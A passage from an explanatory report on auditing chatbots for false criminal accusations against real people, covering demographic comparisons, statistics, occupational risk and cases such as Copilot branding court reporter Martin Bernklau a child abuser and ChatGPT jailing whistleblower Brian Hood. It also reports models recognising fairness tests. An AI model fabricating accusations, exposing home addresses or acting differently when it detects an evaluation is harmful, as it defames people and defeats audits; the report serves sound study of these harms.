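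The model may also associate the new name with a real person. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched 66% of slightly misspelt names to the public figures they resembled, and claimed to know between 3% and 5% of the control names. If a swapped name resembles that of a convicted criminal, the model could confuse the two people, and the auditor could mistake that error for an effect of race or gender. Using many names for each group limits how much one such name can affect the results.

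To test for role reversals, an auditor can write an invented court report and check the model's summaries against it. The auditor swaps the names of the defendant and the witness between versions and asks the model to summarize each one with web search turned off. If a summary presents the witness as the culprit, the auditor can confirm the error from the report. This method doesn't work for fabrications that arise because the model has no information about someone.

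### When adjusting hides the harm

Real women and men differ in how visible they are, how many namesakes they have, what jobs they do and how often the news mentions them. Any of these differences could explain why a model makes false accusations about one group more often than the other. In the invented example below, men are in the news more often.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Often in the news | 200 people, 3% falsely accused | 600 people, 3% falsely accused |
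| Rarely in the news | 800 people, 1% falsely accused | 400 people, 1% falsely accused |
| Everyone | 1,000 people, 1.4% | 1,000 people, 2.2% |

The chatbot falsely accuses 22 of the men and 14 of the women, but an auditor who adjusts for news coverage will find no gap, because the rates within each row are equal. A report should give the unadjusted gap first, because it shows the regulator which group suffers more. The adjusted figures help to explain why.

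Adjusting for a characteristic hides harm when group membership affects that characteristic. Suppose local newspapers report arrests of Black residents more often than similar arrests of white residents, and a model produces more accusations against people who appear in such coverage. Comparing only people with equal coverage would then leave out part of the harm. Similarly, if a few surnames are very common in one ethnic group, a model is more likely to confuse its members with other people who share their names, and adjusting for the number of namesakes would hide that disadvantage.

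The auditor can also create differences between groups by sampling them differently. If the women come from Wikipedia and the men from a voter file, any gap between them partly reflects the difference between the two lists. The auditor should draw both groups from the same list in the same way, and use visibility strata to see where any gap arises.

An early study illustrates how much visibility can matter. In *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name the founders of start-ups and the winners of Nobel Prizes and acting Oscars. They ran each question five times at each of three temperatures. The table gives the share of answers at temperature zero that failed to name the right person, either because the model named someone else or because it declined to answer.

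| People | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel winners | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

GPT-3.5 did worse on women than on men among Oscar winners, but better on women among Nobel Prize winners. This may be because the female Nobel winners had on average 260% more web search results than the male ones, while the female Oscar winners had 17% fewer than the men. A study of only one of these lists could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on the list.

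Both models are now old, and a wrong answer about who won an Oscar is rarely harmful. Recognition can still differ by gender in newer work. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how well models recognise people, and reports a score 0.085 higher for male computer science faculty than for female faculty (p = 0.004). But the software that inferred gender dropped most Chinese and Korean names, so the result mainly concerns people with Western names.

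Refusals can also differ between groups. In Rhue and colleagues' study, GPT-4 declined more often when the founder was a man and invented a name more often when the founder was a woman. De Cesare (2026), in *Gender biases in GPT-4 short biographies*, asked GPT-4 in January 2024 for three biographies of each of 140 notable Italian and French people, half of them women. All 140 had Wikipedia articles in the relevant language. The model wrote all 210 biographies of men but only 192 of the 210 biographies of women.

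The model failed all three times for each of only six women, which accounts for all 18 failures. If gender made no difference, the chance that all six people would be women would be about 1.4%. Treating the 18 failures as independent would put that chance at about three in a million, which greatly overstates the evidence. De Cesare also didn't match the men and women by profession, and most of the six were engineers or chemists, so their field or level of fame may have contributed.

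A refusal can protect someone from a false accusation, so leaving refusals out of the comparison can hide a real difference. Suppose a chatbot answers every question about 1,000 men and falsely accuses 20 of them. It declines all questions about 500 of 1,000 women and falsely accuses 10 of the others. The rate of false accusations is 2% for both groups if the auditor counts only the people the chatbot gave answers about, but 2% for men and 1% for women if the auditor counts everyone. The auditor should report both comparisons, because the women may also have lost useful, accurate answers.

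### Where the demographic labels come from

To compare groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to them. Lists of people rarely include gender or race, so many researchers infer them from names. AlNuaimi and colleagues tested 12 models on Florida voters. The models classified gender correctly for 96% to 99% of voters overall, and for 86% to 95% of Asian voters. Most of the models classified race correctly for only 75% to 85% of voters.

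Overall accuracy can hide much higher error rates in some groups. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) cites a survey of 19,924 scholars in which the best tool for inferring gender misgendered 43% of the Chinese women. Every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents.

Pipal and colleagues also compared tools on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. For those same voters, a conventional program called pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time. Haiku's apparent advantage came largely from leaving out difficult names. It left out a disproportionate number of older Black voters, which distorted comparisons of age.

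Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller, because each labelled group contains people from the other. Suppose a share a of the people labelled as group A really belong to A, and a share b of those labelled as group B really belong to B. If the true rates are p₁ for A and p₂ for B, and labelling errors are unrelated to accusations, the measured rates are

Labelled A: a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₂

Labelled B: b × p₂ + (1 − b) × p₁

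Subtracting gives

Measured gap = (a + b − 1) × (p₁ − p₂)

If 80% of the labels in each group are right, true rates of 2% and 1% become measured rates of 1.8% and 1.2%, and the gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.6. In practice, Pipal and colleagues found that labels from every tool they tested understated the gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters by 36% to 65%.

In an audit of accusations, inferred labels could also make a gap look larger, because the model receives the same name that the auditor uses to infer race. Suppose half of Black people have distinctively Black names, and the model falsely accuses 3% of that half and 1% of everyone else. The true rates are then 2% for Black people and 1% for white people. A tool that labels people by distinctive names would compare 3% with 1%, which doubles the gap from one percentage point to two.

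Statistical corrections may not solve this problem. BIRDiE, the most accurate method in Pipal and colleagues' test, assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the name once race and location are known. That assumption may be reasonable for party registration, but it fails if the name itself prompts an accusation.

Self-reported data avoid these errors. Volunteers can describe themselves, and voter files in six southern US states include self-reported race. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) cautions against using self-reports from one place to validate a tool for another, since the same name can have different associations elsewhere. In a name-swap test, the auditor wants to know which group a name suggests, so surveys of how people perceive names are more useful than the identities of people who have them.

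### Which names models invent

Auditors can also look for bias in the names a model gives when it answers incorrectly. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. The models almost always failed on papers with two citations or fewer. The researchers then inferred the ethnicity of real and invented authors from their surnames.

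The researchers measured the difference with Cramér's V, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they are as different as possible. When they counted every appearance of an invented name, V was between 0.031 and 0.035, which is very small. Chinese names, for example, made up 16.2% of the real author entries and 17.3% of the invented ones. When they counted each distinct invented name once, V rose to between 0.09 and 0.10. English and other Western names were then about 1.5 times as common as expected, and Russian names about two thirds as common.

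*NameBERT* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It examines 1,041 factual questions whose answer is a person's name. GPT-4o's accuracy varied between groups of names, but its wrong answers had a similar mix of nationalities to the right ones.

These results are weak evidence about accusations. Crediting someone with the wrong paper seldom harms them, and there may be no stereotypes about authorship like those about crime. Zhong and colleagues also required the models to give names, with no option to decline. The design would suit requests for examples, such as Eugene Volokh's question about professors accused of harassment. An auditor could repeat such requests many times and compare the demographics of the people falsely named with those of the profession.

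### Changing only the name

In *What's in a Name?* (2025, first released in 2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked models for advice involving a named person, such as what to offer for someone's bicycle, what salary to offer a new lawyer or how likely a candidate was to win an election. They combined 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women with 42 versions of the request, and repeated each combination 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers.

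GPT-4 generally gave less favourable numbers for names associated with Black people and women, and the least favourable for Black women. Basketball was an exception, with better results for Black athletes. Including a relevant number, such as a bicycle's estimated value, removed the differences in most scenarios. This suggests that the name matters most when the model has little other information, as with someone who has almost no public record. Salinas and colleagues measured advice, so their study doesn't show whether accusations follow the same pattern. They also point out that their design identifies the effect of a name, which isn't the same as the effect of race.

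OpenAI researchers tested whether a chatbot's answers change with the user's name. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), they took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. The study covered two genders, four racial groups, 66 common tasks and six models. A judge model compared pairs of answers to detect harmful stereotypes, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John.

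Because answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, such as John getting the nursing suggestion, from the rate of stereotypes in the expected direction. The resulting rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% across random English prompts, but it exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to write a story. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of answers. The judge's ratings matched people's ratings well for gender stereotypes but less well for racial ones, so the racial results are less reliable.

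An audit of accusations could use the same subtraction. If the model makes an accusation only under the Black-sounding name in 30 pairs and only under the white-sounding name in 25, the net difference is five pairs, and most of the 55 mismatches probably reflect chance. One pair of screenshots in which the model accuses only Lakisha is therefore weak evidence of bias.

### A preregistered replication

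An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. The researchers chose their main test before collecting data, then sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The main experiment used 12 applications in each field and 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders.

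None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In the hiring ratings, applicants with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the earlier study. The 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.092 just excluded zero, but the difference was not significant after the correction.

The order of the applicants mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the data can't establish which effect is larger. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes the replication as finding a large effect of rating versus ranking, but Vohra and Ravikiran detected no reversal between those formats, and the effect they measured came from position in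 the list. An auditor of accusations can avoid this position effect by asking about one person per conversation.

Asking about one person at a time also makes the test harder for models to recognise. When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked all four equally. When asked the purpose of such requests, they described 89% as tests of fairness or bias. They also described requests this way when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the identical text may have revealed the test. They never described requests with a single application as tests of fairness or bias.

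Vohra and Ravikiran found a mistake in one of their side experiments. With reworded instructions, Black-sounding names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But those names had been paired with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 in the main experiment, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white-sounding names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. A test of accusations should likewise pair every name with every description, so that one group's names don't appear more often with descriptions of accountants linked to failed companies.

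To find out which disparities their analysis could have missed, the researchers added artificial ones to the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but couldn't distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Their hiring data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the earlier study, but their lending and triage data did not. An auditor of accusations can run a similar check by adding invented accusations to some answers about one group and seeing whether the analysis detects the gap.

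The pain-management audit also found no reliable differences. In its larger study, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. But its smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids, so a difference large enough to matter can exist even when a study finds no significant difference.

### Names are the units, and labels can favour a group

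Asking 1,000 times about one Lakisha and one Emily gives a precise comparison of those two names but almost no information about other names. The arrest adverts in Sweeney's study, for example, varied widely between names within each racial group. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which changes details of invented company founders, uses 36 names and treats each name, not each answer, as the unit for its significance tests. Every name appears with both levels of education, so the study can compare education levels within the same name. Gender and origin differ only between names, so collecting more answers per name can't make up for having too few names in those comparisons.

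The judge model can itself create a gap between groups. In *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), researchers asked six models whether statements were true and changed only the gender in the speaker's job title. Between 5.8% and 23.6% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model and the pair of versions. Some of these changes may be noise, but two models were consistently more sceptical of men.

Even a small difference in the judge's specificity between groups matters when accusations are rare. Suppose a chatbot makes no false accusations, and the judge's specificity is 99.9% for answers about women and 99.5% for answers about men. The judge would wrongly flag 0.1% of answers about women and 0.5% of answers about men, a fivefold gap that doesn't exist. Human checks of every flagged answer would remove this gap. The auditor can also replace names and pronouns with neutral ones before labelling whether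 a claim is harmful, then restore them to check whether it is true.

The table sets out what each study measured.

| Study | Whose names or identities | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rhue and colleagues | Real founders and prizewinners | Whether the model named the right person |
| De Cesare | Real notable people | Whether the model wrote a biography, and how it referred to the person |
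| Zhong and colleagues | Authors the models invented | The ethnic mix of the names |
| Salinas and colleagues | Invented people in requests for advice | Prices, salaries and chances of success |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Users of the chatbot | Stereotypes and quality in answers to the user |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Invented applicants and patients | Ratings, decisions and rankings |
| *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* | Invented patients | Pain ratings and opioid decisions |

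None of these studies measured false harmful claims about the people named. Their designs are useful for an audit of accusations, but their results can't replace one, whether or not they found differences between groups.

### How many people each group needs

Suppose each group has n people and the true person rates are p₁ and p₂. The difference between the measured rates then has a standard error of

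√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

For significance at the 5% level, the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The measured gap will fall below the true one about half the time, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be significant in only half of all audits. To reach 80%, known as 80% power, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

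n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 1% and 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people in each group.

| True person rates | People needed per group | Expected number falsely accused |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 77 and 116 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 | 23 and 47 |

Detecting a gap of 0.5 points instead of 1 takes more than three times as many people. As in the rule of three, n is the number of people, not answers, although more answers per person can make a gap easier to detect. The number of answers per person must be the same in both groups.

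A smaller audit will probably miss the gap, and if it does find one, it will overestimate its size. With 500 people per group and true rates of 1% and 2%, the chance of a significant result is only about 26%. The measured gap would have to be at least about 1.5 points to be significant, while the true gap is 1 point.

Wrong demographic labels increase the required sample size further. If 20% of the labels in each group are wrong, true rates of 2% and 1% are measured as 1.8% and 1.2%, and the audit needs about 6,400 people per group instead of 2,300. Even with an unlimited number of people in the group with the 1% rate, the auditor would need about 1,500 in the group with the 2% rate. If a professional register lists only 400 Black women, an audit of that register can detect only a much larger gap.

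### Many comparisons and combined groups

An auditor who compares several groups, chatbots and kinds of accusation will probably find some differences by chance. If there are no true differences, the chance that at least one of 36 independent comparisons is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, loosens the threshold at each step and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of even one false finding to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Vohra and Ravikiran used, instead limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. It finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as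 significant. The example below has four comparisons.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

One result remains significant with the Bonferroni correction, two with Holm and three with Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm suits a report that will publicly accuse a company of treating a group worse, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for differences that will be tested again. The auditor has to choose the method before seeing the results. Correction also requires a larger sample. With a Bonferroni correction for 36 comparisons, telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2% takes about 4,800 people per group. If the auditor names one main comparison in advance and treats the rest as exploratory, that comparison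 needs only 2,300 people per group.

An audit should report rates for combined categories, such as Black women, because separate figures for race and gender can mislead. The example below assumes that the groups are equal in size.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| White | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Both | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |

A report that gave only the totals by race and by gender would show that Black people have twice the rate of white people and that women have twice the rate of men. Readers might conclude that Black men and white women are also at higher risk, when only Black women have a higher rate.

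To test this directly, the auditor compares the gender gap among Black people, here 2 points, with the gender gap among white people, here 0 points. Detecting this 2-point difference takes about 1,150 people in each of the four groups, because the calculation uses four uncertain rates. Comparing Black women with only one of the other groups uses two rates and would take about 770 people in each.

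The combined pattern for race and gender can be hard to predict from the pattern for each alone. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes most often in responses to users with white-sounding names and least often in responses to users with Asian-sounding names. Salinas and colleagues got their lowest results for Black women's names, but they caution that combining two labels doesn't capture everything about how race and gender interact.

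Inferred labels are often least reliable for these combined groups. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used voter files from the six states with self-reported race. A standard method based on names and location correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. For Hispanic voters, the figures were 85.8% for men and 79.0% for women. These gaps arise partly because many women take their husband's surname.

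In North Carolina, Dasanaike could look up the earlier surnames of women who had changed theirs. Among Hispanic women who shared a surname with a partner of another race, the method classified 10.9% correctly by their current surname and 50.6% by their earlier one. An audit that used current surnames would therefore count most false accusations against these women in another group's rate. Earlier surnames would still misclassify about half of them, so an auditor who wants a rate for Hispanic women needs self-reported ethnicity.

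## Comparing occupations

Some jobs put a person's name beside crimes that other people committed. A court reporter's byline appears above accounts of fraud and violence, and coverage of a trial may name the lawyers, judge, police officers and a whistleblower as well as the defendant. If a language model links a name to a crime but not to the person's role in the case, it should falsely accuse people in these jobs more often than similar people in other jobs. Experiments on language models make this plausible, but the evidence about the occupations is almost entirely case reports.

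### Martin Bernklau

Martin Bernklau reported on trials in Tübingen, Germany, for decades before he began writing about the arts. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how his culture articles were doing. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot answered that a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau from the Tübingen area had confessed in court to abusing children and felt remorse. In a German television report on the video platform alugha, he reads out another answer that made him out to be a 37-year-old drug addict, escapee and hostage-taker. Copilot also called him a con man who preyed on widows, and gave his real address and phone number with directions to his home.

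"They were all court cases I wrote about," Bernklau said in Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick's *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals* (2024). The two ages fit his explanation, since they suggest that Copilot attached details of at least two defendants to his name. But the news reports rely on Bernklau to recognize the cases and don't match each claim to an article.

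Bernklau first went to the authorities. The public prosecutor in Tübingen declined to press charges because no real person had written the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. A data protection official contacted Microsoft, and the claims disappeared, but Copilot was producing them again three days later. Bernklau then hired a lawyer, who sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist demand and got no reply. The lawyer warned him that a lawsuit could take years, be expensive and achieve nothing.

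Copilot's answers changed again after the news coverage. When The Decoder asked about Bernklau, Copilot correctly described him as falsely accused, drawing on a broadcaster's report. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) describes this as an automatic response that Microsoft had set up. By November, Bernklau said, Copilot and other chatbots no longer answered questions about him. An auditor who asked about him three times that year could have recorded an accusation, an accurate answer and a blocked name.

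In May 2026, *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that Bernklau's attempt at legal action had "initially failed", but did not mention a judgment. Later that month, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews about companies. Google says it will appeal, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The ruling might help someone in Bernklau's position, but it concerns a different company's product and doesn't settle his dispute.

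### Brian Hood

In 2005 Brian Hood, chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and the criminal case that followed lasted nearly a decade. Hood was never charged. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, and Fortune (2023) reports that constituents began telling him about ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison for the bribery.

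In The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, Hood says the answers ran to five or six paragraphs, some of which had all the names, dates and places right. The text then claimed that he had spent 30 months in jail. A reader who checked only the names and dates in the accurate paragraphs might have trusted the rest.

Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the first step in an Australian defamation claim. He says the company ignored it at first and later pointed to a disclaimer on its website. OpenAI then corrected the description of his role in a newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message. These changes reduced the damages he could expect, and in early 2024 he dropped the case because a trial would have cost too much.

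Bernklau's name appeared beside many crimes, and readers had to infer his role from the position of his byline. News coverage mentioned Hood in connection with only one crime and presumably often called him a whistleblower. ChatGPT got his role wrong even though its training documents probably stated it outright, so clearer labels in news articles might not prevent every such error.

### How the role could get lost

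In the Nieman Lab article, Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues that Bernklau's name appeared so often near words about abuse and fraud that a language model became likely to use those words when writing about him. Thorne reports no experiment. German newspapers also usually withhold defendants' full names, so the reporter's may be the only full name in a court report. If that contributes to the problem, court reporters should be at greater risk in Germany than in countries where newspapers name defendants.

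The same confusion can occur when a chatbot searches the web, because the retrieved part of an article may include the byline and the crime but not the sentence that identifies the suspect. UTS describes a 2025 case in which a graphic designer illustrated a *Sydney Morning Herald* story about Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who disappeared in 1970. The newspaper credited the designer as usual, and Google's AI summary then identified the designer as the alleged murderer, so a single credit can apparently cause this error even for someone who hasn't spent decades reporting on crime.

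Copilot's accusations against Bernklau may have come from its training, from pages it retrieved but didn't cite, or from both. The citations it gave don't explain them. It cited videos about a Hitler museum and the Nuremberg trials, and only the fourth video it linked came from Bernklau.

### Experiments on confused roles

The most direct experiment tests whether models distinguish the person who acts from the person acted upon. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared 94 simple sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with passive versions that kept the meaning and versions that swapped the two people. Human volunteers' similarity ratings reflected who did what to whom. But in four language models, the internal representations of two sentences were similar when the grammar matched, even if the roles were reversed.

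Some components of the models did track the roles reliably, so the information was available but had a weak influence. The models, which included GPT-2, were small and old, and none had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Current models could easily explain who saved whom, but it is unclear whether they still lose track of the roles when they answer from what they retain of thousands of articles.

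Research on training suggests how that could happen. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), researchers trained models on new facts written as ordinary narrative. The models could answer simple questions but did badly on questions that required reasoning with the facts, which suggests that they had mostly learned which words occur together. News reports are also narrative, so models may learn from them in the same way.

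*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a model can combine true statements into a false one. When a request has two conditions, the model may follow only the more common pattern. For example, it may name men when asked for female AI scientists. A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), found that the error rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of how much more common the dominant pattern is. In crime reporting, the common pattern is that the person named beside a crime is the suspect, and a reporter or whistleblower is the exception.

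Models can also confuse roles in a text they are given. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025) used a GPT model to extract facts from press reports of violence in Colombia. The model was nearly perfect when an article described one attack by one group on one set of victims, but could struggle with several events or parties. The researchers removed articles about multiple events and checked 514 of the rest by hand. The remaining mistakes about attackers occurred where the article did not make clear who they were. Similarly, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that legal research tools sometimes presented one side's argument as the court's own statement.

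These experiments support parts of the mechanism, but none of them included questions about real people in different occupations, so they can't show that a court reporter is more likely than a sports reporter to be falsely accused.

### A test with matched reporters

An auditor could test this by comparing court reporters with sports and culture reporters from the same newspapers. Their articles would have similar readerships and be about equally likely to appear in the training data or be open to search engines. The auditor would then pair each court reporter with a colleague who has written about as many articles and has about as many namesakes.

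The auditor should sort reporters by what they have published rather than by current job title, which would have put Bernklau among the culture reporters. For example, court reporters could be those with at least half their articles about crime, and the comparison group could be those with under 2%. Critics who review crime novels need a separate group, since their names also appear in text about murders. The auditor should leave Bernklau out, because his case prompted the hypothesis.

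The question should contain the reporter's name and town, as Bernklau's did, but not the job. "Who is the court reporter Jane Doe?" would supply the job, and the audit tests whether the model leaves it out. The auditor asks the question about each person ten times with web search on and ten times with it off, each time in a new conversation.

For every false accusation, a coder looks for a matching case in the person's own articles. A match on the type of crime alone means little, because someone who has covered 500 trials has almost certainly covered a fraud. The coder should also require a matching detail, such as the defendant's age or the method, but ignore the town, because the question already named it. To estimate how many matches occur by chance, the coder also compares each accusation with the articles of another court reporter who has covered a similar number of trials. The coder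 isn't told which reporter wrote which articles. If 24 of 40 accusations match the person's own cases and only six match the other reporter's, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

A judge model could help search the articles, but it may mistake a role reversal for a true claim because the article and the accusation share so many words. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025) warn in *HalluGraph* that checkers based on similarity of meaning tolerate swapped names. Their alternative turns the source and the answer into networks of people and relationships, then compares them. It scored 0.98 on structured legal documents and about 0.89 on harder tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

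| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Court reporters have a higher rate, and the claims match their own cases | Role reversal |
| Court reporters have a higher rate, but the claims match another reporter's cases equally well | The model links the name to crime in general and fabricates the rest |
| The gap appears only with search on | The model loses the role when it reads retrieved pages |
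| The gap appears only with search off | The role gets lost in training, and search corrects the error |
| The groups have similar rates | No support for the hypothesis, unless the sample was too small |

Sample size is a serious constraint because there are few court reporters. By the formula for comparing two groups, an audit needs about 280 people in each group to distinguish a person rate of 1% from one of 5%. With 100 in each, it could reliably detect only a difference as large as that between 1% and 10%. Most auditors would have to combine newspapers from several regions or countries to find enough reporters.

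The case would be stronger if the error rate rose with the number of crime stories, because that pattern could not come from a difference between court reporters and other journalists. The auditor has to hold the total number of articles constant, or the pattern might only reflect how visible each reporter is. Suppose three groups of reporters have 1,000 articles each, of which 10, 100 and 500 are about crime. The ratio of crime stories to other articles is then about 0.01, 0.11 and 1, rising roughly tenfold at each step. If the person rate rose from 1% to 3% at the first step, the logarithmic relation from the overshadowing research would predict about 5% at the second.

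The relation might also level off. A reporter with thousands of crime stories is more likely to have a staff profile or a journalism prize, and so to appear in texts that clearly identify them as a reporter. This would still fit the mechanism, but the auditor should predict it before running the test to avoid using it to explain away a failure.

Matching can't remove every difference between reporters, so an experiment with invented articles would help establish the cause. The auditor gives the model the same crime report in three versions: without a byline, with the byline "Jane Doe", and with that byline plus the sentence "Jane Doe covers the courts for this newspaper". Each time, the auditor asks, "Who is Jane Doe?" If the answers describe her as the offender with the second version but rarely with the third, the missing statement of her job is the likely cause.

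### Lawyers, police, politicians and academics

Similar comparisons would work for other occupations, where the evidence is even thinner.

| Occupation | Evidence of higher risk | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Case reports and one small test | Criminal defence lawyers and property lawyers |
| Judges | Hypothesis only | Judges in criminal and civil courts |
| Police officers | Hypothesis only | Detectives and officers in administrative posts |
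| Whistleblowers | Case reports, chiefly Hood's | Executives of similar rank at companies without a scandal |

Law Society Gazette's *Law Society’s concerns over Google’s AI tool* (2025) reports a small test in which the Law Society of Ireland, which represents solicitors, asked Google for the last five solicitors struck off, meaning barred from practice. Four of the five people named in the AI Overview had never lost their licence, and the summary wrongly cited the society's website as its source. The result is alarming for those four, but a request for names can't show whether solicitors are at greater risk of such errors than dentists. Comparing the two professions would require random samples from both registers.

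Politicians face other risks. Opponents publish hostile and sometimes false claims about them, which a model can repeat without confusing anyone's role. Users are also more likely to ask a model leading questions about a politician's rumoured scandal. US senator Marsha Blackburn wrote in November 2025 that Google's open model Gemma had falsely accused her of crimes, according to The Daily Upside (2025). Her complaint alone can't show whether politicians face more such claims than other famous people. An auditor could compare politicians with athletes or television presenters of similar visibility, ask neutral and leading questions separately, and check whether each accusation had already appeared in print.

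Academics may be at risk because of what they study, as with the scholars of sexual ethics whom ChatGPT named as harassers. Comparing criminologists with geographers at the same universities would help test this. People can also be at risk because they publicly denied an accusation. The law professor Jonathan Turley wrote an article about the harassment claim ChatGPT invented against him. Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI* recounts that Microsoft's Bing repeated the claim and cited his article as proof. Publicity doesn't always have this effect, since Copilot later handled the coverage of Bernklau correctly. Auditors should therefore record who has publicly denied an accusation and report the results for those people separately.

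## What existing measurements show

As of 5 December 2026, no published study appears to have sampled real people from a defined list, asked language models about them, and reported how often the answers contained false, harmful claims. Companies may have run such audits privately. The closest published figures come from tests of factual accuracy, which count every kind of mistake.

### PersonQA

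In April 2025, OpenAI was still publishing results from PersonQA, its internal test that asks models for publicly available facts about people. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report for two new models, gave hallucination rates of 16% for the older model o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

The card also gives each model's accuracy but doesn't define the denominators. For each model, the two figures add up to less than 100%, which suggests that both are shares of all questions and that the model mostly declined to answer the rest. The last two columns below assume this interpretation.

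| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The share of questions answered wrongly doubled from o1 to o3, but much of the increase came from o3 answering questions that o1 would have left unanswered. Among the questions each model answered, o3 was wrong 36% of the time and o1 25%. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate ones. OpenAI expected the smaller o4-mini to do worse because small models retain less about the world, but wrote that it needed more research to explain the difference between o1 and o3.

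Willison (2025) doubted that the increase deserved dozens of headlines and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how famous the people were, how OpenAI chose them, or which facts it asked about.

### From a wrong birthplace to a false accusation

A wrong answer on a test like PersonQA shows that the model guessed when it should have declined. This matters because a model that never guessed would fabricate very few accusations. But the test is a poor measure of how often the guesses are harmful, because a wrong answer to a narrow question, such as where someone was born, only gives the wrong town. An open question such as "Who is Jane Doe?" leaves the model room to invent a criminal conviction.

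PersonQA's published results don't show what share of wrong answers is harmful. If a model gets 33% of questions about people wrong, false harmful claims could appear in 0.33% of all its answers or in 0.0033%, depending on whether one wrong answer in 100 or one in 10,000 is harmful. The errors MonperrusBench gives as examples include no accusations, but it covers only one man.

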